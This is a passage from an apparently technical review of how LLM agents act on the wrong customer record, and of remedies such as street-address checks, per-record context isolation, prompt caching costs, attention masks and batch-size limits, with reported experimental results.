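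The second account contained none of the orders the customer was asking about, which probably prevented some errors, because an agent can't cancel an order it can't find. If the two customers had bought similar things, agents might have changed the wrong account more often.

Newer models made the same error. In 40 conversations each, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account 11 times and GPT-6.1 Sol 7 times. With the full list, neither model changed the wrong account, but Claude completed only 2 of the 40 tasks and GPT only 9. They usually asked for an email address, which the simulated customer didn't have.

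Listing the accounts also created a privacy problem. Agents often read both profiles to tell the two customers apart, then repeated details from the wrong one. Masking the addresses prevented most of this, but in 64% of the conversations the researchers could check, the agent named the other customer's street when it asked which address was right.

The street check avoids both problems by making the comparison inside the tool. If two accounts match, the lookup returns an error with the number of matches and a request for a street address, but no account identifiers. The agent asks the customer for the address and passes it to the tool, which compares it with the stored addresses and returns an identifier only if exactly one matches.

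If the customer gives the right street, the zeros in the table follow from the design, because an agent cannot change an account whose identifier it never receives. The experiment was needed to show that the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks. No agent's completion rate was more than 6 percentage points below its rate with one customer.

The check does not prove who the customer is, since anyone who knows Marta Jansen's address would pass. If two people in one household had the same name, the check could not distinguish them and would return an error. Zhao and colleagues did not test customers who lie or don't know the address on file. They also did not test whether simply telling agents to ask for the street would work as well as the check.

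### Deployed tools and incidents

Zhao and colleagues had a model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools to find out whether real tools hide records. Some came from benchmarks, and the rest from agent toolkits and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of the 211 non-benchmark tools that limit their results, 85 gave no sign when more records existed. In 73 of these, the underlying service reported that there were more, but the tool didn't pass this information to the agent.

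This would seldom hide one of two matching customers, because 79 of the 85 tools return at least ten records. It matters more for common names or vague searches. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned a single match where several could exist, and three of those were in benchmarks. The researchers chose the toolkits and servers by hand, so these counts don't show how common the problem is across all deployed tools.

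Agents may also miss records that a tool would have returned if asked. Zhao and colleagues cite Petrova and colleagues, who studied logs from one public tool service and found that no agent asked for a second page of results. Such an agent could miss Jansen's record even if the tool's output showed that more results were available.

These tests and surveys do not measure how often deployed agents act on the wrong record. Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn against treating their 26% as such a rate, because they designed the tasks to be confusing. A company can investigate its own incidents if it keeps the original request, every tool result and the final call. If the right account number never appeared in the tool results, the tool hid it or the agent's search missed it. If both accounts appeared and the request fitted either, the request was ambiguous. If the agent had identified Jansen's record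 and then sent Jensen's number, it used the wrong identifier.

### Using the wrong identifier

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing misbinding in the strict sense. It uses simulated tasks in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. A program checks whether the agent established every fact its action depends on, and whether each fact came from the right record. An agent that reads $49.99 on one charge has not established the amount of another, even if the second charge is also $49.99.

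The researchers tested five models, each in two agent programs, on 131 tasks that required a single action. In 37% to 67% of the runs in which an agent acted, it acted before it had all the evidence. When it had all the evidence, the action was correct 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and program, and 83% of the time in the other. Claude Opus 5 was right every time in both programs.

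In the nine better combinations, therefore, at most about 7% of these well-prepared actions can have used a wrong identifier. The true share is probably lower, because a wrong amount or tool also counted as a failure. But each run had one action, and the agents had investigated thoroughly, so the results don't show how often an agent would mix up account numbers while paying 20 refunds in a row.

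An agent that has chosen the right record must still copy that record's identifier into the tool call. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models copy random strings almost perfectly but sometimes fail badly on long runs of the same letter. Transformers commonly copy by finding where the last few characters they wrote appeared earlier, then writing whatever came next. Those characters usually appear in only one place in random text but in many places in a long run of one letter, so matching them doesn't show how much of the run the model has copied.

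Similar identifiers might cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose the two Martas' orders are ORD-2026-00418 and ORD-2026-00473. Once the model has written "ORD-2026-004", that prefix matches both orders, so the model has to rely on the binding between Jansen and her order to continue correctly. Guo and colleagues did not test this case, but such identifiers are common. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that business tools show to agents, including sequential ticket numbers and codes based on the time of creation. With these schemes, records created close together can have identifiers that begin with the same characters, whereas fully random identifiers usually differ from the start.

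Copying also gets less reliable as lists grow. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on copying numbers into program code. On average, the outputs contained 63% of the numbers for lists of 100, 16% for lists of 300 and 7% for lists of 500. Several models copied lists of 100 almost perfectly. For some models, more than half of the outputs for lists of 500 contained none of the numbers, probably because the models abandoned or reformatted the list rather than making many separate mistakes. The scores don't show whether any number ended up in another's place.

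A copying error isn't always a misbinding. In one example from *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B copied "Serena Williams" as "Serrena Williams" in a tool call. The misspelled name didn't come from another record. An exact search for it would probably find nothing, but a search that tolerates spelling differences could return another person's record, and the agent might then act on it.

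### Longer workflows

In a longer task, an agent may respond to a failed search by creating a duplicate of a record that already exists. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had to update incident INC_051 and attach all further work to it. When the lookup failed, the agent assumed that the incident did not exist, created a new one, and acted on that record instead.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 business applications. Most tasks took more than 100 steps, and the best models of spring 2026 completed 3.8% of them. In most failed checks, the checking program could not find a record that the agent should have created. Wrong values were less common, which suggests that agents failed to do a step more often than they did it to the wrong record.

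A record can seem to be missing because the agent attached it to the wrong customer. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company customer called Arcturus Digital in an accounting program. The agent also entered the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the program saved her as an individual customer. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and an accounting entry to her record.

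The agent later opened a report that showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000, and concluded that everything was correct. The checking program searched for invoices under Arcturus Digital and found none. The agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points for this mistake. It had used the same customer record throughout, so the mistake was not a misbinding, and checking that all the identifiers agreed would not have revealed it.

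Agents also have trouble when the right record depends on evidence elsewhere. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents answer questions about a simulated company. The agents could only read data, so the test measures wrong answers. But an agent that relied on a wrong answer could then act on the wrong record.

In one question, the agents had to identify which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Each offer listed the last day its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. In another, they had to identify which engineer had the most open tasks on the company's roadmap, when the system contained both an abandoned roadmap and a current one. Across the two questions, the agents answered correctly in one of 72 runs.

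The strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, searched least on these questions. They averaged 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six questions, and always gave an answer. They seem to have stopped at the first plausible record. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six runs of a different question, where a field in one system identified which of two conflicting databases was authoritative.

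This evidence comes from only two questions about one company, but the difficulty is similar to that in the calendar tasks, where the right event also depended on time or context. An entity-aware gate would not necessarily help, because it would stop the agent only if the other offers were among the candidates and scored close to the chosen one. An agent that stops searching at the first plausible offer may never read the dates that show the offer is wrong.

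## Keeping records apart, and other remedies

A model that never reads Marta Jensen's request cannot give her refund to Marta Jansen. Context isolation applies this to a whole list by giving each record its own model call:

1. A program takes one record from the list and notes its identifier.
2. It starts a new call that contains the instructions and this one record, with no earlier conversation.
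3. It stores the answer under the identifier from step 1.
4. When every record has an answer, ordinary code joins the answers into a table by identifier.

The program already tracks which record it sent, so the model doesn't have to write the identifier. The program can also put the account number into the payment, which avoids the risk that the model copies a similar number from another order.

Isolation prevents shifted lists, because the model no longer writes a list. It also stops a suspicious request from making the model judge Priya Nair's claim more harshly. It doesn't prevent invented amounts or mistakes within a record, such as using the $95.00 that Jansen first asked for. Some mix-ups between customers also remain, mostly because they happen outside the call.

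| What goes wrong | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record fetched | The program searches for "Marta J" and sends Jensen's record in the call for Jansen | Fetching by a unique identifier |
| Shared notes | One call saves "Marta is due $312.50" to a memory that later calls read | Separate notes for each record |
| Faulty join | One call fails, and the program matches the remaining answers to customers by position | Joining by identifier |
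| Merging call | A final call reads all the answers and writes the table | Building the table with code |
| Record that mentions someone else | Jansen's message quotes an email about Jensen's refund | Checking the amount against Jansen's account |

Earlier answers can also influence later ones. In *Judged in Company*, models wrote verdicts on a batch of items one after another. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. An agent that handles one ticket at a time but keeps its previous answers in the conversation may therefore still let one customer's case affect another's, although the experiment didn't test this setup.

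### What isolation costs

Suppose a company has 200 records of 300 tokens each and instructions of 1,500 tokens. The records take up 60,000 tokens however the company divides them. If it sends them all in one call, it includes the instructions once, for a total of 61,500 input tokens. If it sends them in batches of ten, it repeats the instructions in 20 calls, and the total is 90,000. With one record per call, the instructions alone take up 300,000 tokens and the total is 360,000, almost six times as many as in a single call.

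Prompt caching removes most of this difference. The provider stores its computations for the opening part of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the standard price for reading stored text as 0.1 times the normal input price, with lower rates of 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1. Storing the text costs 25% more than normal input, according to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page for the Claude models.

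With *n* calls, *S* tokens of instructions, *L* tokens per call for the records and a reading rate of *c*, the cost in full-price tokens is

*nL* + *S*(1.25 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

| Method | Calls | Cost without caching | Cost with caching at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one call | 1 | 61,500 | 61,500 |
| Batches of ten | 20 | 90,000 | 64,725 |
| One record per call | 200 | 360,000 | 91,725 |

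At a rate of 0.05, isolation costs 76,800, and at 0.025 about 69,300. *Judged in Company* gives a rule for comparing isolation with uncached batches. In a batch of *k*, the instructions cost *S*/*k* tokens per record, compared with *cS* for an isolated record with caching, so isolation is cheaper if *c* is less than 1/*k*. The two break even at batches of ten at the standard rate, and at batches of 40 at 0.025. Batches that also use the cache are always cheaper than isolation.

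These savings require the shared text to be identical in every call and to come before the record. Providers also set a minimum length for the cached opening, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so 1,500 tokens of instructions may be too short. In that case, lengthening the prompt can lower the cost. If the company added worked examples until the instructions reached 4,096 tokens, isolation would cost the equivalent of about 147,000 tokens at the standard rate, compared with 360,000 for the shorter prompt without caching.

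The stored text normally expires after five minutes without use. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also lists a one-hour version, which costs twice the input price to store. Calls that start before the first one has stored the instructions can't reuse the stored copy, so a program should complete one call before sending the other 199.

The calculation leaves out output tokens, which can matter more. Short answers take about the same number of tokens whether records are processed separately or in batches, but reasoning models write more reasoning for a question asked alone. At the rates Srivastava and colleagues measured, 200 isolated records would take 590,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 142,000 in batches of 15, and output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. Those rates come from benchmark questions, and reading an amount from a refund request should take far less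 reasoning.

When each record gets its own call, that call can still ask for several fields. Pipal and colleagues asked eight models for up to 25 labels per tweet, in batches of 25 tweets. With ten labels per tweet, seven of the models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their accuracy with one label. So a single call about Jansen could probably return her amount, order number and reason.

### How much isolation helps

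Zhao and Flanigan (2026), in *Read Once, Answer Many*, asked Llama 3 8B questions about short texts, with either one question per prompt or many. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the text, grouping the questions lowered the F1 score from 87.2% to 84.3%. On DROP, where the model often has to count or calculate, F1 fell from 58.1% to 42.6%. All the questions in a prompt were about the same text, so the loss came from the presence of other questions and answers rather than from confusion between records.

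For judgments, the main benefit of isolation is consistency. In one example from *Judged in Company*, Qwen3-4B saw a student's answer alone and graded it correct, as a human had. It graded the same answer "partial" in two random batches and correct in a third, each time with a probability of at least 85%. Across five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving items to new random batches of 25 changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short answers. For star ratings of reviews, which are easier, it changed only 3% to 4% of decisions about whether a review was positive.

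The isolated verdict is sometimes less accurate than the majority verdict from batches. The researchers looked at items where the isolated verdict disagreed with the majority verdict from 15 batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label more often. Isolation keeps other claims from affecting the verdict on Nair's claim, but the model can still misjudge it. This matters less for copying a refund amount, since the right amount never depends on another customer.

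Sharing a call also causes trouble when someone averages the results. Suppose each judgment has its own random error with variance σ², and each call shifts all its judgments by a common amount with variance τ². The average of *n* judgments then has an error variance of

(σ² + τ²)/*n* with separate calls, and σ²/*n* + τ² with one shared call.

More judgments reduce the first expression towards zero, but the second never falls below τ². If there are 80 judgments, with an individual error of 10 points and a shift of 3 points, the average is typically off by 1.2 points with separate calls and 3.2 points with a shared call.

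*Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) had models estimate a probability for each of 80 user sessions per product, either in one call or in 80 separate calls. The individual estimates from the two methods correlated strongly (0.73 to 0.93), but the averages for each product were less accurate when the sessions shared a call. On one dataset, a shift common to the estimates explained only part of the lost accuracy. A company that averages fraud scores over a month of refund requests could have the same problem even if each score looked reasonable.

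### Sub-agents and recursive calls

Agents can isolate records by delegating them to sub-agents, which are model calls with their own contexts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict version in which the model opens a new context for a subproblem, reads only that context while working there, and returns only the answer to the context that made the call.

A main agent that has read all the records can still mix them up when it delegates them to sub-agents. It may write Jensen's order number into the task for Jansen's sub-agent, or match the returned answers to the wrong records. A program that loops over the records avoids both errors, because it passes each record on unchanged and stores each answer under that record's identifier.

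In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have the model write such a program itself. Their system stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and first few words. It writes code that divides the text, calls a model on the pieces and combines the results.

They tested this on 50 questions from Oolong, the benchmark of questions about whole collections, and on 20 harder questions that require comparing pairs of entries. GPT-5 was the main model, and GPT-5-mini processed the pieces.

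| System | Oolong | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 reads the whole prompt, and can run code and call a model | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Prompt stored as a variable, no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Prompt stored as a variable, with model calls on pieces | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On Oolong, storing the prompt outside the model helped only when the model could also call another model on the pieces. Without those calls, it had to sort texts by keywords, which is a poor way to judge what a text is about. On the pairs, most of the improvement came without those calls, so much of it was due to code. With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little. The scores also don't show how many errors were misbindings. The model decided where to divide the text, so a piece could contain many records.

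The average cost per Oolong question rose from $0.14 to $0.43. A typical run was cheap, but a few runs in which the model did not readily find an answer were very expensive. Model-written code can also fail. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and its Oolong score fell from 48.0 to 26.0 when the pieces could make further calls. Developers know in advance that a program for a refund queue should visit each request once, so a loop written by a person is cheaper and more predictable there.

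### Attention masks between records

An attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens each token can read, can also keep records apart within a single call. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026) puts several texts and their questions into one prompt and lets each token read only the shared instructions, its own text and its own question and answer. The mask replaces the attention score of every other token with −∞, and since exp(−∞) = 0, those tokens get no weight. In the earlier example, where a blurred lookup gave Jensen's value 27% of the weight, a mask between the two requests would reduce this to zero.

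The method also numbers the tokens of each text as if that text came directly after the instructions. The model's computations are then the same as in separate calls, apart from rounding errors. Glavas and colleagues tested six open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The answers matched those from separate prompts 91% to 100% of the time, and accuracy differed by at most one point. Because the model writes all the answers in parallel, the method was up to seven times as fast as the standard method.

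Zhao and Flanigan use a similar mask for many questions about one document. It restored Llama 3 8B's scores to what they were with separate prompts, 87.2% on SQuAD and 58.2% on DROP. On long documents with 64 to 256 questions, an older model ran 3.7 to 6 times as fast as it did with standard software, but Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters ran only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast. With 16 questions about a 512-token document, the method was no faster. Refund requests share only their instructions, so the speed gain would probably be modest. Both methods also require control over the software that runs the model, which customers of an online service don't usually have.

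Other masks separate the records only while the model processes them. In *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022), tokens in one section of the context can't attend to the other sections, but tokens in the question and answer can attend to every section. This lets a model take in more text than its context window normally allows. It doesn't prevent misbinding, because the lookup still runs over all the records.

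Processing the records in separate sections might even make misbinding more likely. Each section uses the same position numbers and is processed without access to the others, so a model that marks records by their order could mark every record as the first. It would then have to tell Jansen and Jensen apart by name alone. This is an inference from how binding seems to work, not a measured effect. *MateICL* (2025) reports that as the number of sections grows, the question gets less attention and the model has trouble identifying it. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) reports worse step-by-step reasoning.

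Training can make up for some of these losses. In *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024), the model reads each retrieved passage separately and uses all of them together only when it processes the final part of the prompt. After further training to read this way, models did about as well on 11 benchmarks as with full attention. Without such training, reusing passages that the model has read separately lowers accuracy significantly, according to *SIFT* (2026), because the model processes each passage without information from the others. This separation is a drawback when an answer combines several documents, but a company would want it for the records of unrelated customers.

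### Remedies for a shared prompt

Some companies will still put many records into one prompt, because it's cheaper or because their software works that way. The evidence is stronger for some of the usual remedies than for others.

| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Smaller batches | Tested: protects accuracy, but barely reduces contamination |
| Voting over several orders | Tested: leaves more than half of the changed decisions |
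| Identifier beside every field | Common advice |
| Output that repeats the identifier and quotes its source | Common advice, though a program can verify the quotes |
| Separate checking call | Tested on unsupported statements, but not on batches of records |
| Training on multi-record tasks | Tested only on related tasks |

#### Smaller batches and voting

It is better to limit the number of records in a batch than the number of tokens, since Chen and colleagues found that padding the items made little difference. The limit also has to suit the model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 model began to produce repetitive or malformed output in batches of more than 50. In Pipal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy at the largest batch sizes (between 250 and 1,000 tweets), while Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points.

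Small batches do much less to make judgments independent. In *Judged in Company*, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the verdict on the same item judged alone when prompts held five items, compared with 12% to 23% when they held fifty, so most of the effect comes from adding the first few other items.

Repeating each batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict removes only part of the remaining influence of neighbouring records, and it uses more tokens than processing each record in isolation. Votes over nine orders still left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between verdicts from different sets of batches. For the 200 records above, nine passes in batches of 25 would take 648,000 input tokens without caching. Isolation would take 360,000 and remove the neighbours' influence entirely.

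#### Identifiers and quotations

In a long record, the customer's name may be far from the amount. One remedy is to write the record's identifier beside every field, as in "R7Q refund due: $87.25". This should help because models can look up an attribute by the name attached to it, but the remedy hasn't been tested directly. The identifiers should also look different from one another, since similar keys caused more misbinding in Enouen and Galhotra's tests. "R7Q" and "K2M" are probably safer than two order numbers that differ only at the end.

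Asking the model to repeat the identifier on each line of its output lets a program check that every identifier appears exactly once. This check catches omissions and duplicates, but it doesn't show that the amount next to each identifier is right. Repeating the identifier may also help the model keep its place.

The model can quote the passage that contains the amount. The program then checks that the quotation appears in the record with the identifier the model gave, and that the amount appears in the quotation. If the model wrongly lists $312.50 for Jansen, one of these checks will fail unless her own record also mentions $312.50. The checks would miss an error in which the model lists the $95.00 she first asked for, because that amount does appear in her request. They would also raise a false alarm if the model changed a word while quoting, so a company should measure how often this happens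 before it rejects answers automatically.

#### A separate checking call

A second model call can catch errors that text matching cannot, such as an outdated amount. Each call should include only one record and the answer proposed for it. A checker that reads the whole batch has to find Jansen's record among the others, so it could make the same mistake as the first model. Checkers also miss errors, as GPT-5-mini did in Huang and Lane's test even when it had the evidence.

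Checking every record separately uses up the savings from batching. If each check contains 200 tokens of instructions, the 300-token record and a 20-token answer, checking 200 records takes 104,000 input tokens. With the original call, the total is 165,500, compared with 91,725 for isolation with caching at the standard rate. Checks therefore make more sense as an addition to isolation, or for the few records where an error would be serious.

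#### Training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing up long texts with code. In the same recursive system, the trained model outperformed the original by a median of 28% on four other tasks. They also trained a smaller model on a version of MRCR with two similar passages in 64,000 tokens, and its performance improved on a version with eight passages in a million tokens. Both models learned to break up the text, so the results don't show that training makes a model better at keeping records apart within one context.

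Training a vision model to point at objects one by one improved its answers about crowded pictures. A comparable exercise for text would use batches of records for customers with similar names and reward the model only if every field is right. It is not yet known whether this would reduce misbinding.

### Tasks that need several records at once

Isolating records is the wrong choice when the answer depends on comparing them. A model given only Marta Jansen's request can't determine whether she and Marta Jensen are one customer who misspelled her name, whether two people have claimed a refund for the same order, or which five complaints are most urgent.

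For some of these tasks, code can make the comparison instead of a model. If isolated calls first extract the amounts and order numbers, code can sort the amounts and find orders that appear twice. Judging whether two differently written records describe the same customer is harder, because the model has to weigh small differences in names and addresses against each other.

Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, studied how many records a model should see at once when grouping those that describe the same thing. They tested GPT-4o-mini on sets of records from product lists, citations and similar sources. Accuracy was fairly stable from four to nine records per set and fell clearly beyond nine or ten. With sets of nine, the model generally did best when the records described four different things, with about the same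 number of records for each.

The model also grouped records more accurately when those for the same thing were next to each other than when they were in random order. The researchers used the correct answers to arrange the records in this test, but their complete method has to estimate which records belong together from the similarity of their text.

The method groups the records in sets of nine, chooses one record to represent each group, and compares the representatives in new sets until no more groups can merge. Fu and colleagues compared this with showing the model only two records at a time, the minimum for a comparison.

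| Dataset | Accuracy, pairs | Accuracy, sets of nine | Calls, pairs | Calls, sets of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 88% | 90% | 30,230 | 280 |
| Alaska (products) | 81% | 82% | 24,540 | 2,040 |
| AS (geographic data) | 70% | 70% | 7,850 | 410 |

Showing the model nine records at once did not reduce accuracy and eliminated most of the calls, because each set contains many pairs. Two hundred records form 19,900 pairs. A set of nine contains 36 of them, so about 553 sets could cover them all if no pair appeared twice. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current models can probably handle larger sets, but the best size would still need testing.

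These results depended heavily on an automatic check. For each record, a program checked whether any record in another group was more similar to it than the least similar record in its own group. If so, the program moved the record next to the group it resembled and asked the model again. This raised accuracy from 60% to 90% on Cora, from 35% to 82% on Alaska and from 52% to 70% on AS, while using roughly 10% to 15% more tokens. The check relies on a text similarity measure, so it could wrongly bring together two different customers with nearly identical details.

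The best order for finding duplicate records may be a bad one for reading out refunds. Putting Jansen next to Jensen makes their differences easier to see, but it also places two similar names and two plausible amounts side by side. A company can avoid this conflict by separating the two tasks. The first call compares only names, addresses and account numbers, and omits the refund amounts so that the model can't confuse them. After the model has identified which records belong to the same customer, each customer's records go into a separate call.

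Removing fields can also raise or lower accuracy. In a set of electronics listings whose text fields contained many errors, Fu and colleagues raised accuracy from 61% to 72% by dropping most of those fields and keeping the title. In a cleaner set of citations, the same step lowered accuracy from 88% to 82%. In customer records, the name and address would have to stay, and a free-text complaint might help or hurt depending on how reliably it identifies the person who wrote it.
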